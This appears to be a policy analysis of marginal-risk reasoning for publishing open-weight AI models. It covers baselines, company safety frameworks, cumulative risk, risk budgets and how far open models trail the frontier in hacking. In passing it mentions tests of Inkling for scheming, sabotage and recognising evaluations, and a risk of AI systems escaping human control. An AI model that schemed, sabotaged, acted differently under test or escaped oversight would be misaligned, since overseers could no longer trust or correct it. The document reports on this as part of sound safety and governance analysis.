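| Child sexual abuse material | Full | Nothing |

Musser (2023) calculated how much language models reduce the cost of writing propaganda, but this careful study still leaves the added risk unknown. A propagandist also has to run fake accounts and avoid moderators, which probably costs far more than the writing. If so, a large saving on the text would reduce the total cost of a campaign only slightly.

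Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff (2023) wrote the complete study, which covers child sexual abuse material. As a baseline, they found that realistic computer-generated images made up less than 1% of the material on forums devoted to it. They traced most of the generated images to Stable Diffusion's open models and showed that users had switched off its watermarking. They also explained that the harm would grow even if no further children were abused to make the images, because moderators and police would have to search through convincing fakes to find real victims, and people caught with real images could claim that they were fake.

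Kapoor and colleagues argue that an incomplete study may be correct in everything it covers, but does not establish on its own whether open models increase the risk. The biological weapons study, for example, did not compare the model with the internet, so readers cannot tell from it whether the model adds a great deal of risk or none.

The count of six out of seven also needs some care. Kapoor and colleagues looked for studies that discussed openness but did not require them to compare open models with anything else, so they judged some studies on a question those studies were not designed to answer. The review shows that policymakers could not find the answer in these studies, which is a serious gap, but it covers only one study per subject, so it can't show how common the gap was.

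*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) reports that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools and closed models. It adds that a comparison made on the day of release cannot determine how much harm will follow, because users may fine-tune the model later.

What a government should do in the meantime depends on who has the burden of proof. If developers may publish unless somebody demonstrates added risk, every gap in the research favours publication. If developers must first show that a release adds no risk, the same gaps can prevent them from publishing harmless models.

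### Limits of the framework

Even a complete analysis of marginal risk is not enough to decide whether to publish a model. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework provides no way to weigh the added risk against the added benefits, or to count what people lose when a developer keeps a model private. A developer might reasonably release a model with a moderate marginal risk that hospitals and researchers badly need, and withhold one with a small risk that offers them nothing new.

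The framework also cannot account for misuses that nobody has thought of, because an analyst begins by naming a threat. Kapoor and colleagues left out the much-discussed danger of AI systems taking control from humans because they considered it speculative.

Finally, the framework can help identify a useful defence, but it doesn't ensure that anyone will adopt it. To reduce intimate imagery, developers of open image models would have to work with social media companies and with sites such as CivitAI, where people share customised image models. Each controls only part of the problem and may prefer to leave it to the others.

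### Absolute and relative increases

Expressing added risk as a percentage of the baseline can mislead people, even when the analyst has measured it well. Koessler and colleagues give the example of a 5% increase in deaths, which would be far worse for heart attacks than for shark attacks. If heart attacks killed 5 million people a year and sharks killed 10, a 5% rise would mean 250,000 more heart attack deaths a year and one more shark death every two years. They conclude that developers should state the increase in absolute terms.

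How much risk an uplift ratio implies depends on how often attempts would succeed without AI. Hong and colleagues' combined estimate was that AI made success on a typical laboratory task 1.4 times as likely. If the same ratio applied to real attacks, AI would add 0.04 percentage points to the chance of success where 1 attempt in 1,000 would otherwise succeed, and 4 points where 1 in 10 would. A company that reports only the ratio leaves out the success rate without AI, which readers need to tell a minor problem from a serious one.

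An absolute figure can also be compared with a limit. Koessler and colleagues suggest a rule limiting how many percentage points a model may add to the chance that criminals cause a given amount of economic damage. Other industries have numerical limits too, though usually for total risk. British nuclear regulators consider a yearly risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

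In 2024, AI companies did not appear to have clear limits on the likelihood and severity of harm they would accept. Koessler and colleagues think companies should start setting such limits, but consider estimates of AI risk too unreliable to be the only basis for a release decision. For now, they would use the estimates mainly to help choose capability thresholds, which companies can test for more reliably.

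### From framework to federal policy

In July 2024 the American government adopted marginal risk as the basis of its policy on open weights. The policy appeared in NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights Report* (2024), which President Biden's order had commissioned. NTIA received 332 public comments, in which companies such as Meta and Microsoft and civil society groups such as the Center for Democracy and Technology urged it to judge open models by the risk they add.

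NTIA's *Background* chapter defines a risk as marginal only if it is greater with open weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technology or from smaller models, and greater than the risk from weights that are already public. A strict reading of this definition excludes most sexual image abuse, because people commit it with models below the 10-billion-parameter threshold. Changing the baseline can therefore exclude the harm that Kapoor and colleagues rated as considerable. NTIA also warned that the existence of other unsafe systems does not make it wise to publish one more.

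NTIA found too little evidence to conclude either that the government should restrict open weights or that it never should. It opposed a ban at that time partly because a ban would stop researchers from gathering the missing evidence. NTIA's *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* calls quantifying marginal risk "extremely difficult", even for someone who could perfectly predict how models will perform.

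Waiting for evidence before restricting a model's weights could make the restriction useless, a problem NTIA acknowledged. Researchers mostly study models that are already public, so proof that the weights are dangerous may arrive only after people have downloaded them.

NTIA's *Recommendations* try to get around this with a monitoring programme. The government would keep a list of possible risks, including unlikely ones. For each risk it would choose one or more warning signs, a threshold for each sign and possible responses. It would then collect evidence, compare it with the thresholds and consider acting when a sign crossed its threshold and the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits.

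The most useful warning signs would come from closed models, because open models tend to reach the same abilities later. Once testers find a dangerous ability in a closed model, the government has some time before that ability appears in weights anyone can download. NTIA called this time the "policymaking runway" and wanted the government to measure it.

In 2024, most commenters who gave NTIA an estimate said open-weight models trailed closed ones by six months to a year and a half. The gap may now be shorter for hacking. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that the open-weight GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released that February. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the same result for narrow hacking tasks.

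The government could respond by requiring a licence before release, allowing a model only as a hosted service, or ordering sites to stop carrying certain weights. NTIA thought such restrictions would impose substantial burdens and should require significant evidence, and noted that they would depend on other countries agreeing to similar ones. In many cases it expected other measures to work better, such as controls on dangerous materials, stronger email filters or support for victims. But it admitted that the government did not yet have the capacity to monitor and respond to many of these risks.

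The choice of warning sign can affect whether a government acts on software attacks. A threshold based on models' ability to write attacks could have prompted action in 2026, when open models came close to Mythos Preview. A threshold based on the time between a flaw's disclosure and its use in an attack would not have, because that time has barely changed. A government that wants to act in time therefore has to rely on signs of ability and accept that it will sometimes restrict a model that would have done little harm.

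## Choosing the baseline, and how risk can accumulate

Marginal risk is measured against a baseline, so the choice of baseline partly determines the result. Suppose a company tests how often novices complete a dangerous laboratory task. With its new model, 14% succeed, and the company allows a release to add at most 2 percentage points to the success rate people could reach anyway. The table compares the model with five baselines, using made-up figures.

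| Baseline | Success rate in the baseline | Added by the new model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5% | 9 points | Fails |
| The models of 2023 | 6% | 8 points | Fails |
| The company's previous model | 11% | 3 points | Fails |
| A competitor's current model | 13% | 1 point | Passes |
| The riskiest model already public | 15% | −1 point | Passes |

The first two baselines never change. The other three usually rise as companies release better models, so a model that fails today could pass unchanged in six months.

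Real scores show the same effect. On Moonshot's hacking test, the published version of Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47.7 points higher than the company's previous model, K3, and 23.9 points higher than GLM-5.3, but 4.7 points lower than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. It would therefore have failed a release rule against outscoring the company's previous model, but passed one against outscoring the best open model in this comparison.

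### Baselines before and after AI

In *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, Chen and Alaga describe two kinds of baseline. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023, and a post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. They warn that if developers shift towards post-AI baselines, each new model may look safe compared with the last while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

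Somebody deciding whether to publish a particular model needs a comparison with today's public models, which shows what one more release would change. A society deciding whether it can live with the overall result needs a comparison with 2023, because that shows how much more dangerous AI has made the world, including the contribution of earlier models.

Both kinds involve more than checking what information is available. A commenter on Anthropic's 2023 policy pointed out that a search engine may record a search for bomb-making instructions and pass it to the police. If so, a chatbot that gives the same instructions without keeping a record adds risk, even though the information was already public. The concern is greater for open-weight models, whose developers can't monitor their use.

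### How small increases add up

Suppose a rule allows each release to be up to 5% riskier than the riskiest model already public, and every release uses the full allowance. If total risk follows the riskiest model and starts at R₀, then after n releases it is

R(n) = R₀ × 1.05^n

After twelve releases, the risk is 1.8 times what it was at the start, although every model passed the test. If the rule instead used a fixed baseline, and no model could be more than 20% riskier than the starting level, the first three releases would pass, because 1.05^3 is about 1.16. The fourth would fail, because it would take the risk to 1.22 times the starting level.

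Lowering the 5% limit may not help. David Krueger, the machine learning professor who testified to Canadian lawmakers, points out that developers can meet a limit on marginal risk by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. Twenty-four releases that each add 2.5% also raise the risk to 1.8 times the starting level. Risk also grows faster when there are more developers. If ten companies each add 1% in a month, the risk rises by about 10% that month, and at that rate it more than triples in a year.

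These figures are not a forecast, since many models are less dangerous than ones already public and add little risk, and better defences can reduce the risk between releases. The example also assumes that testers can measure a 5% increase, which they probably can't. Even Hong and colleagues' trial with 153 novices could easily have missed a doubling of the odds of success. Tests could therefore miss every increase in a long series of small ones, which Williams and colleagues call the "boiling frog" dynamic.

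The post-AI baseline is also very hard to lower when an open-weight model sets it. If the riskiest public model is hosted, its developer can lower the baseline by strengthening the safeguards or withdrawing the model, but copies of an open-weight model remain in circulation. One careless publication can therefore make every later model of similar ability look acceptable.

### What the companies' policies allow

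In October 2025, Williams and colleagues counted thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks. At least six of them referred, openly or by implication, to risk relative to competitors' models: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Four of the six have since published new versions of their frameworks.

OpenAI's clause dates from April 2025 and is part of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described in May 2026 as still the foundation of its approach. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own requirements. It must first rigorously confirm that the situation has changed and judge that relaxing them would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce that it is relaxing them and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

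Anthropic has changed its position the most. Its first policy, in September 2023, allowed it to lower its safeguards if society's defences improved or dangerous information became more widely available. But the company would not count the effects of other companies' language models, to avoid a "race to the bottom". The fact that those models posed a catastrophic risk, it wrote, "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". It allowed an exception only in an extreme emergency, and only after consulting governments.

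In October 2024 Anthropic widened the exception. If a competitor passed one of Anthropic's capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards because it would add little to the risk. If it did, it would also acknowledge the overall danger and urge the American government to regulate.

Anthropic then rewrote the policy in February 2026. In the version that took effect in July, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company no longer promises to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what others do. It separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it can't commit to following alone.

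The new policy makes the comparison with competitors more visible. If Anthropic judges that the industry's total risk is high and justifies going ahead partly because its own share of that risk is small, it must publish what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards and explain how this affected its decision. It must also describe the benefits of continuing and what it did to encourage regulation. If this argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees parts of the policy, must approve the risk report.

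Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) lets Google DeepMind consider competitors when it judges whether its safeguards against misuse are good enough. If similarly capable public models have few safeguards, the company considers the added risk from its own release likely to be low. It may also accept weaker security for a model's weights if that security matches what other developers use for similar models, or if it decides the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

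Meta's older policy, the *Frontier AI Framework*, used the most demanding definition of danger. Its highest risk level was for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Williams and colleagues report that Meta explained this to mean the catastrophe would not occur without that particular model. If two companies had equally dangerous models, each could argue that an attacker would have used the other company's model instead, so neither model would meet the definition.

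Meta changed this in April 2026. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, a model now reaches the High level if releasing it could "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, and Meta may release it only after reducing the risk to moderate or lower. An equally dangerous rival model no longer clearly justifies a release. The older phrase remains as one of two ways to reach the Critical level.

Under Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), the company considers how much a model adds to currently available tools, including open-weight models. Amazon's February 2025 framework refers to uplift beyond public research and "existing tools, such as internet search". Williams and colleagues think these tools might include other companies' models.

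The table compares the baseline each company uses to define dangerous ability with the way it treats competitors' models.

| Company | Baseline for dangerous ability | How competitors' models can matter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The tools of 2021, for biology and chemistry | They can justify weaker safeguards, on stated conditions |
| Anthropic | For novel weapons, a world such as one with only the models of 2023 | They can help justify going ahead, with disclosure and the board's approval |
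| Google DeepMind | A world without generative AI, for misuse | They can help show that safeguards are sufficient |
| Meta | A world without general-purpose AI | They can affect whether a model "uniquely enables" a catastrophe |
| Microsoft | Currently available tools, including open-weight models | They can affect the risk rating itself |
| Amazon | Public research and existing tools | Unclear |

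OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind use a fixed baseline to decide whether a model is dangerous, but a moving baseline can influence how they respond. Any of them could find that a model had crossed a threshold and still release it with weaker protection than the company would otherwise require, because a competitor had already done something similar. At Microsoft, a moving baseline can affect the rating itself, because better open-weight models could keep a new model's rating below the level that requires extra safeguards.

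### When a competitor's model is a fair comparison

Williams and colleagues work through what a company would have to establish before it could lower its safeguards without adding to the total risk:

1. The competitor's model has passed the capability threshold.
2. The competitor's safeguards are weaker.
3. Lowering the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the total risk.

Companies find it hard to judge even their own models, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4. They know much less about a competitor's model, whose developer may have exaggerated its test results or used different tests. A company also can't see all of a competitor's safeguards, because developers keep some of them secret. If it overestimates the competitor's abilities or underestimates the competitor's safeguards, it has a reason to lower its own safeguards, and commercial pressure makes these mistakes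 more tempting.

The first two steps are much easier if the competitor's model is open-weight. Anyone can download and test the model, and its safeguards are easy to remove. A public open-weight model is therefore a sounder baseline than a hosted one.

The third step is still difficult. For misuse, Williams and colleagues list three conditions for the total risk to stay the same, assuming the two models are equally capable.

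| Condition | What has to be true | Their judgement | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | Attackers know about the competitor's dangerous model | Questionable | Nobody has made its abilities public, or attackers choose a better-known model |
| Low switching costs | Attackers can easily use it instead | Questionable | It needs hardware or technical skill that they lack |
| No complementarity | Attackers gain nothing from having both models | Unlikely | Each model is better at a different part of the task |

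How easy a model is to run matters especially for open weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, is too large for most amateurs to run. If another developer published a model that was equally good at hacking but ran on a laptop, comparing the two models' test scores would show no added risk, even though far more people could use the new one.

These conditions apply only to deliberate misuse. Harm from bad medical advice, or from a chatbot that worsens someone's mental illness, grows with the number of people exposed, so a second careless company adds to it even if the first is just as careless. The risk of AI systems escaping human control can also add up. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of causing such an event, the chance that at least one does is 1.99%. Google's framework seems to reflect this difference. For models that could greatly speed up AI research, it does not list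 competitors' models among the factors for judging whether the safeguards on a release are sufficient.

The comparison with open models makes most sense for protecting weights from theft, because a thief gains little by stealing a model if an equally capable one is free to download. Williams and colleagues read the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI as allowing companies to compare their models with open ones when deciding how well to protect their weights. They find it less clear whether the code allows this for other safeguards.

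If every company may weaken its safeguards to respond to the weakest in the industry, the least responsible company can set the standard for all of them. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer slows this race to the bottom but doesn't prevent it. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards would stop 95% of dangerous requests and a competitor's would stop 50%. OpenAI could lower its figure to 60% and still keep its promise. If the competitor then fell to 20%, OpenAI could lower its figure again. Only OpenAI's separate condition, that the change must not meaningfully increase overall risk, would prevent this, and that condition depends on the third and hardest step.

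### Krueger's objection

Krueger rejects the use of marginal risk to justify dangerous AI development, even when companies measure it well. He compares such development to a laboratory that modifies viruses so carelessly that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. This would not become acceptable because another laboratory was equally careless. The chance of a pandemic within a year is about 11% with one such laboratory and 21% with two.

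He also objects that this way of thinking discourages cooperation. If all the developers together create an unacceptable risk, they should agree to stop, but in a marginal analysis each developer treats the others' behaviour as fixed. And he argues that counting only its own share of the risk doesn't help a company's case much. There are three to ten leading developers, depending on how one counts, so each company's share should be roughly a third to a tenth of the total. If the total is a substantial chance of human extinction, even a tenth of it is far too much.

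A commenter replied that one developer's marginal contribution could be much smaller than that. In the commenter's example, each of three developers independently has an 80% chance of building an AI system powerful enough to kill everyone. Whichever succeeds first decides the outcome, and there is a 10% chance that its system is safe enough to prevent the disaster. With n developers, the chance of disaster is

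P(n) = 0.9 × (1 − 0.2^n)

| Developers | Chance of disaster | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

The third developer adds only 2.88 points, about a tenth of what an equal share of the total would be. Krueger accepted the correction. His equal division works better when the risks are small. If each of three developers independently had a 1% chance of causing a disaster, the third would add 0.98 points to a total of 2.97%, which is almost exactly a third. He added that the developers' risks are not really independent, because they use similar technology. If one company's methods turn out to be unsafe, the others' probably are too, which makes each company's marginal contribution smaller still. But more developers also mean more competition, which could encourage all of them to take greater risks.

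The correction makes the problem with marginal risk clearer. Each of the three developers adds 2.88 points to the risk from the other two, so their marginal contributions add up to less than 9 points, while the total risk is 89%. Holding each developer responsible only for its marginal contribution would leave no one responsible for the remaining 80 points.

Courts have dealt with a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker exposed to asbestos in five mines, when exposure in any two would be enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mining company could argue that the worker would have become ill even without the exposure in its mine. Courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five companies liable.

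Another commenter thought Krueger was attacking an argument nobody makes, since people at AI companies mostly believe they are improving the chances of a good outcome. Krueger replied that he was criticizing the concept's official role, not anyone's private motives. OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote the argument into their frameworks, which supports his reply.

The objection is weaker when a release really duplicates something people already have. Williams and colleagues note that biologists sometimes reason this way about a virus that many laboratories already study, though biologists work under much stricter regulation than AI companies. Publishing the weights of a model that is worse than several existing open models in every respect, including the hardware it needs, adds very little danger. Krueger's argument applies mainly where several companies are each helping to create a danger that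 none of them has yet made unavoidable.

### Whether one company's restraint protects anyone

The companies' best argument is that a cautious developer may accomplish nothing by holding back alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful developers would set the pace and the cautious one would lose its ability to do safety research. When Anthropic wrote its policy, it acknowledged that this situation had not arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. Google similarly considers some safeguards much less valuable to society if only some developers adopt them.

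The benefit of withholding a model depends on what share of attackers would use another one instead. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a release would add 1,000 expected deaths a year if no similar model existed. If 80% of the attackers would have found and used an equally helpful public model, the release adds 200. Withholding the model prevents no deaths only if that share is 100%, which would require the awareness and switching conditions to hold for every attacker.

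Holding a model back can also gain time. In the same example, if a competitor will publish an equally dangerous model in six months, a company that withholds its own until then prevents about 500 expected deaths. Defenders can use those months to repair software or prepare medical countermeasures. A competitor's expected release is therefore a much weaker argument for publishing than a release that has already happened, but Anthropic's 2024 clause treated a competitor that was about to cross a threshold like one that already had.

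Anthropic's argument is also mainly about pausing development, and it is less persuasive as a reason to publish weights. A company that keeps its weights private can still compete with other developers, sell access to the model and use it for safety research. It loses some influence and goodwill among people who build on open models, and a company whose business depends on open models would lose more.

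Whether companies could agree on restraint depends on their incentives. In a prisoner's dilemma, each company gains by breaking the agreement whatever the others do, so somebody has to enforce it. In a stag hunt, each company would prefer to hold back if it were confident the others would too. Krueger thinks very large risks make the situation more like a stag hunt, because a company that expects its own project to end in disaster has little reason to go first.

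Anthropic has made two conditional promises that would suit a stag hunt. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model can make a strong case for its safety, it will match or exceed their overall precautions and delay its own models until it can. It will also delay if it has a clear lead. But a single competitor without a convincing case would release Anthropic from the first promise. Both promises apply only to models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, so they offer no protection against a weaker model that helps people make biological weapons.

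People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up in the 2026 rewrite of its policy. The discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* includes a dispute over whether the company had ever promised to pause on its own. Either way, under its 2023 rule Anthropic normally could not use a competitor's carelessness to justify being less careful itself, and the current policy has no such rule.

### Repairs

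The simplest fix is for developers to name and date their baseline. Without a date, readers can't tell whether "no significant added risk" means compared with a world before chatbots or with a model published last week. Chen and Alaga recommend that developers state whether their baseline is pre-AI or post-AI, disclose more about what affects the risk, and prepare to reduce total risk before it becomes unacceptable. OpenAI already does part of this by referring to the tools of 2021, though it uses that reference only to define a threshold.

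A baseline fixed at a past date has a drawback, however. Suppose the limit is 20% above the risk in 2023, and one developer ignores it and publishes a model that raises the risk by 50%. A second developer with a slightly weaker model would fail the test, even though its release would add little risk. Applying the rule strictly would impose a real loss on the second developer and its customers for a small gain in safety. But an exception would give developers a reason to wait for someone else to break the rule.

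Developers could report risk against both kinds of baseline, which would at least stop a small marginal figure from hiding a large total. Anthropic has promised to say when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if its contribution to the industry's total is small. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the company's risk reports as a way to signal concern about the industry. But a warning alone does not reduce the risk, and a company could publish one and still release the model.

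A shared risk budget would go further: a regulator would limit the total risk from all models and count the risk added by each release against that limit. This would address Krueger's point about small steps, because twenty-four small increases would use as much of the budget as twelve larger ones. It would also prevent ten companies from each using a separate allowance. Publishing a model's weights would use more of the budget over time than hosting the same model, because a hosted model's share could return to the budget if its developer withdrew it, while an open-weight model's share would remain in use until society's defences improved.

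Someone would have to measure the risks and divide the budget, and nobody can yet do either reliably. Allocating the budget first come, first served would give companies a reason to release dangerous models quickly. Equal shares would reward companies that had no useful model to release. The regulator would also need authority over every important developer, including those in other countries. Anthropic thinks third parties should ideally decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough. Current policies are far from this. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that leading companies' frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear decision authority, all of which a budget would require.

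Until regulators can run such a budget, they can use the two baselines for different decisions. If a model adds substantially to what is already public, withholding its weights can prevent harm. If it adds almost nothing but the total risk has risen far above its 2023 level, withholding it will achieve little. The government should then focus on measures that work against every model already in circulation, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and repairing vulnerable software.

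## Rules tied to distance from the frontier

Without a shared risk budget, a developer can use a simpler rule that combines a capability test with marginal risk. The developer publishes a model if it is no more dangerous than those already public or is far enough behind the best closed models. OpenAI made both comparisons before it published gpt-oss.

Let d be the new model's ability in some dangerous field, O the ability of the best open-weight model already public, and C(t) the ability of the best closed model on date t. The first half of the rule allows publication if d ≤ O. The second half allows it if

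d ≤ C(t − L)

where L is the required lag. The new model may then be as good as the best closed model was L months ago.

If the rule had only its first half and every developer obeyed it, O would never rise, and open-weight models would stop improving in that field. The second half lets O keep rising, L months behind the closed models. Because the two halves are joined by "or", a developer may publish anything up to the higher of the two limits. One developer who publishes too early therefore raises the limit for everyone else, however long L is.

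### Three tiers of duties

Concordia AI and Z.ai, the company behind the GLM models, published the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* in November 2026. Under the framework, a developer's duties depend on how far its model is from the closed frontier.

| The open-weight model is | Duties |
|---|---|
| More capable than the best closed models | The most intensive evaluation before release, a third-party audit and continuous monitoring afterwards |
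| Level with them | Standardised evaluation and shared safety guidance |
| Well below them | Simplified evaluation, with self-governance by the community and industry |

The framework does not define "well below" in months or benchmark points. This leaves much of the judgment to the developer, which has a commercial interest in placing its own model in the lowest tier. The monitoring duty is hard to carry out on downloaded weights, and the framework suggests indirect methods, such as watching for abuse of similar hosted models and tracking modified copies on public sites.

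The tiers determine how thoroughly to test a model, and a separate system of zones determines whether to publish it. The developer may publish a model in the green zone, where the risk stays broadly acceptable even after somebody retrains the model for harm. In the yellow zone, the developer restricts or stages the release, for example by hosting the model while evaluating the weights. A model in the red zone has crossed a red line, meaning it could lead to an outcome the framework treats as unacceptable, and the developer suspends the release. A model can cross a red line while trailing every closed model, so distance from the frontier is not enough to justify publication.

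Concordia AI and Z.ai also argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a hosted one, because safeguards are easy to remove from published weights. An open-weight model as capable as the best closed models is therefore more dangerous than they are, which makes the lighter duties of the middle tier hard to justify.

The framework gives Z.ai's own GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then Z.ai widened hosted access, and finally it published the weights.

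### How Thinking Machines decided to publish Inkling

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) explains why the American company published the weights of two language models, Inkling and Inkling-Small. Neither was among the most capable models, so the company mainly considered whether publishing them would add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models, which is the first half of the rule.

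Its own tests covered three areas. The first set measured what the models knew about hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. The second covered requests for harmful content and misuse of the models as agents with tools. The third paired harmful prompts with harmless ones that looked similar, in 17 languages and in text, images and audio. In all three areas, the results were similar to those of other open-weight models.

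Four outside organisations also tested Inkling before its release. Scale AI looked for general misuse that broke Thinking Machines' rules for the model. Handshake AI tested conversations with vulnerable users on subjects such as suicide, eating disorders and child safety. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and weapons. Apollo Research looked for scheming, sabotage and signs that the model could recognise a test. Thinking Machines also ran a fine-tuning study to find the models' worst-case abilities, as OpenAI had done with gpt-oss.

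The company concluded that publishing Inkling was unlikely to add material risk. It said that showing a model does not advance the frontier of dangerous capability is "important but not sufficient", because a model can still make an existing ability easier to use. It also considered how easily people could obtain and customise Inkling, and what difference its ability to process images and sound might make. For example, a novice might get more help from a model that can examine a photograph of a failed experiment than from an equally knowledgeable one that only reads text.

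Because this conclusion rests on a moving baseline, it cannot show that the total risk is acceptable. Thinking Machines partly addresses this problem by also asking whether society's defences are ready. It proposes widening access in steps, from monitored hosting to public weights, and choosing the most open option that the evidence supports at each step. A model that fails today could pass later, once those defences are ready.

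### What Amazon disclosed about Ergo

Amazon published the weights of Ergo, its model for programming and office work, on 1 December 2026. In its announcement, Amazon (2026) reported Ergo's scores on twelve benchmarks, along with its speed and price. These figures show how useful Ergo is but don't directly measure its danger.

Business Today's *Amazon unveils Ergo, its first open weight AI model* gives little safety information. Amazon said it had assessed Ergo for harmful content, agent behaviour and privacy, and that anyone running their own copy must secure it themselves. These categories don't show whether Amazon tested a version retrained to be harmful, or how Ergo compares with other open models in biology and hacking. Amazon's own *Frontier Model Safety Framework* says that severe risks from frontier models need specialised evaluation methods.

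International Business Times' *Why Jeff Bezos Is Cheering as Amazon Gives Away Ergo* reports that Ergo scored 38 on Artificial Analysis' general index, compared with 46.6 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which was already public. Judged by that index alone, Ergo would easily pass the first half of the rule, but a lower general score doesn't show that it is worse at hacking. Ergo scored higher on Amazon's own software engineering test, by 65.4 to 58.6, and Moonshot had weakened K3.1 Pro's hacking ability. Ergo also needs less memory to run, because it has 1.1 trillion parameters to K3.1 Pro's 2.8 trillion.

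Thinking Machines described how it compared Inkling with existing models, so outsiders can judge whether the method was sound. Outsiders have to compare Ergo with existing models themselves, after its weights are public.

### How far open models trail

The second half of the rule requires measuring the open-weight lag, which is how long the best open-weight model takes to reach an ability after the best closed model does. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag in hacking at four to seven months. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months.

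To estimate the lag, AISI finds a closed model that performs about as well as the open one and compares their release dates. It gave each model five attempts at 70 short hacking tasks. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older, at all four levels of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

Open models were further behind on long attacks. AISI built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to break into fully, and estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to do it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking.

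AISI considers the long attacks weaker evidence because it has far fewer of them than of short tasks. The networks also lacked active defenders. The true lag may be slightly shorter, since AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models.

In December 2025, AISI used other organisations' data to estimate the gap in general ability at four to eight months. A general figure like this can hide large differences between tasks, as some of the scores Amazon published with Ergo show. The last column covers GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which Amazon counts as the previous generation of closed models.

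| Test | Best open-weight model | Best closed model | Best of the previous closed generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE (programming) | 77.9 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 75.2 (Claude Fable 5.2) | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (programming) | 63.3 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 65.2 (Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5) | 20.8 |
| Terminal-Bench Science 0.1 | 35.7 (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 70.2 (Fable 5.2) | 9.0 |
| FrontierSWE v2 (programming) | 31.5 (Ergo) | 69.9 (Fable 5.2) | 31.2 |
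| Amazon's test of very long tasks | 20.5 (Ergo) | 72.6 (Fable 5.2) | 7.3 |

The best open model leads every closed one in the comparison on DeepSWE, so there is no lag on that test. On Amazon's very long tasks, the best open model scores less than a third of what the best closed one does. Amazon ran many of these tests itself, and none directly measures hacking or biology. But the results suggest that a developer could make the lag look long or short by choosing the test.

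### When an open model could cross the same line

Suppose a closed model crosses a danger line on 5 December 2026. A rule with a lag of L months allows an open-weight model to cross the same line L months later. The table lists the resulting dates for several lags. It also includes a real case. By 1 September 2026, OpenAI had concluded that its hosted model Astra met the company's Critical threshold for hacking.

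| Lag | Where the figure comes from | If a closed model crosses on 5 December 2026 | Counting from Astra, 1 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | AISI, short hacking tasks | 5 April 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| 7 months | AISI, long attacks | 5 July 2027 | 1 April 2027 |
| 10 months | AISI, longest lag measured in 2025 | 5 October 2027 | 1 July 2027 |
| 12 months | A stricter rule, for illustration | 5 December 2027 | 1 September 2027 |

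If the lag that AISI measured applied to Astra, somebody could publish the weights of a model with similar hacking ability between January and April 2027. This estimate is uncertain because AISI warned that its result could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April 2026. At least one open model did so on one measure. GLM-5.3, released in August, came close to Mythos Preview in Anthropic's test of attacks on a browser component, only four months after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview.

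A rule that requires open models to trail the frontier by a set time delays releases only if that time is longer than the existing lag. If open developers need five months to catch up, a four-month rule would not delay any releases. A twelve-month rule would make them hold finished models for another seven months, and all of the rule's safety benefit would come from that added delay.

AISI counts the lag from a closed model's release. The company may know about a dangerous ability weeks or months earlier, while it is still testing the model, but most defenders can't use the model to prepare until they have access to it. A rule meant to give them time should therefore start the count when they get access. For organisations outside Anthropic's selected group, the two-month restriction on Mythos Preview would have used up half of a four-month lag.

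### Where the rule fails

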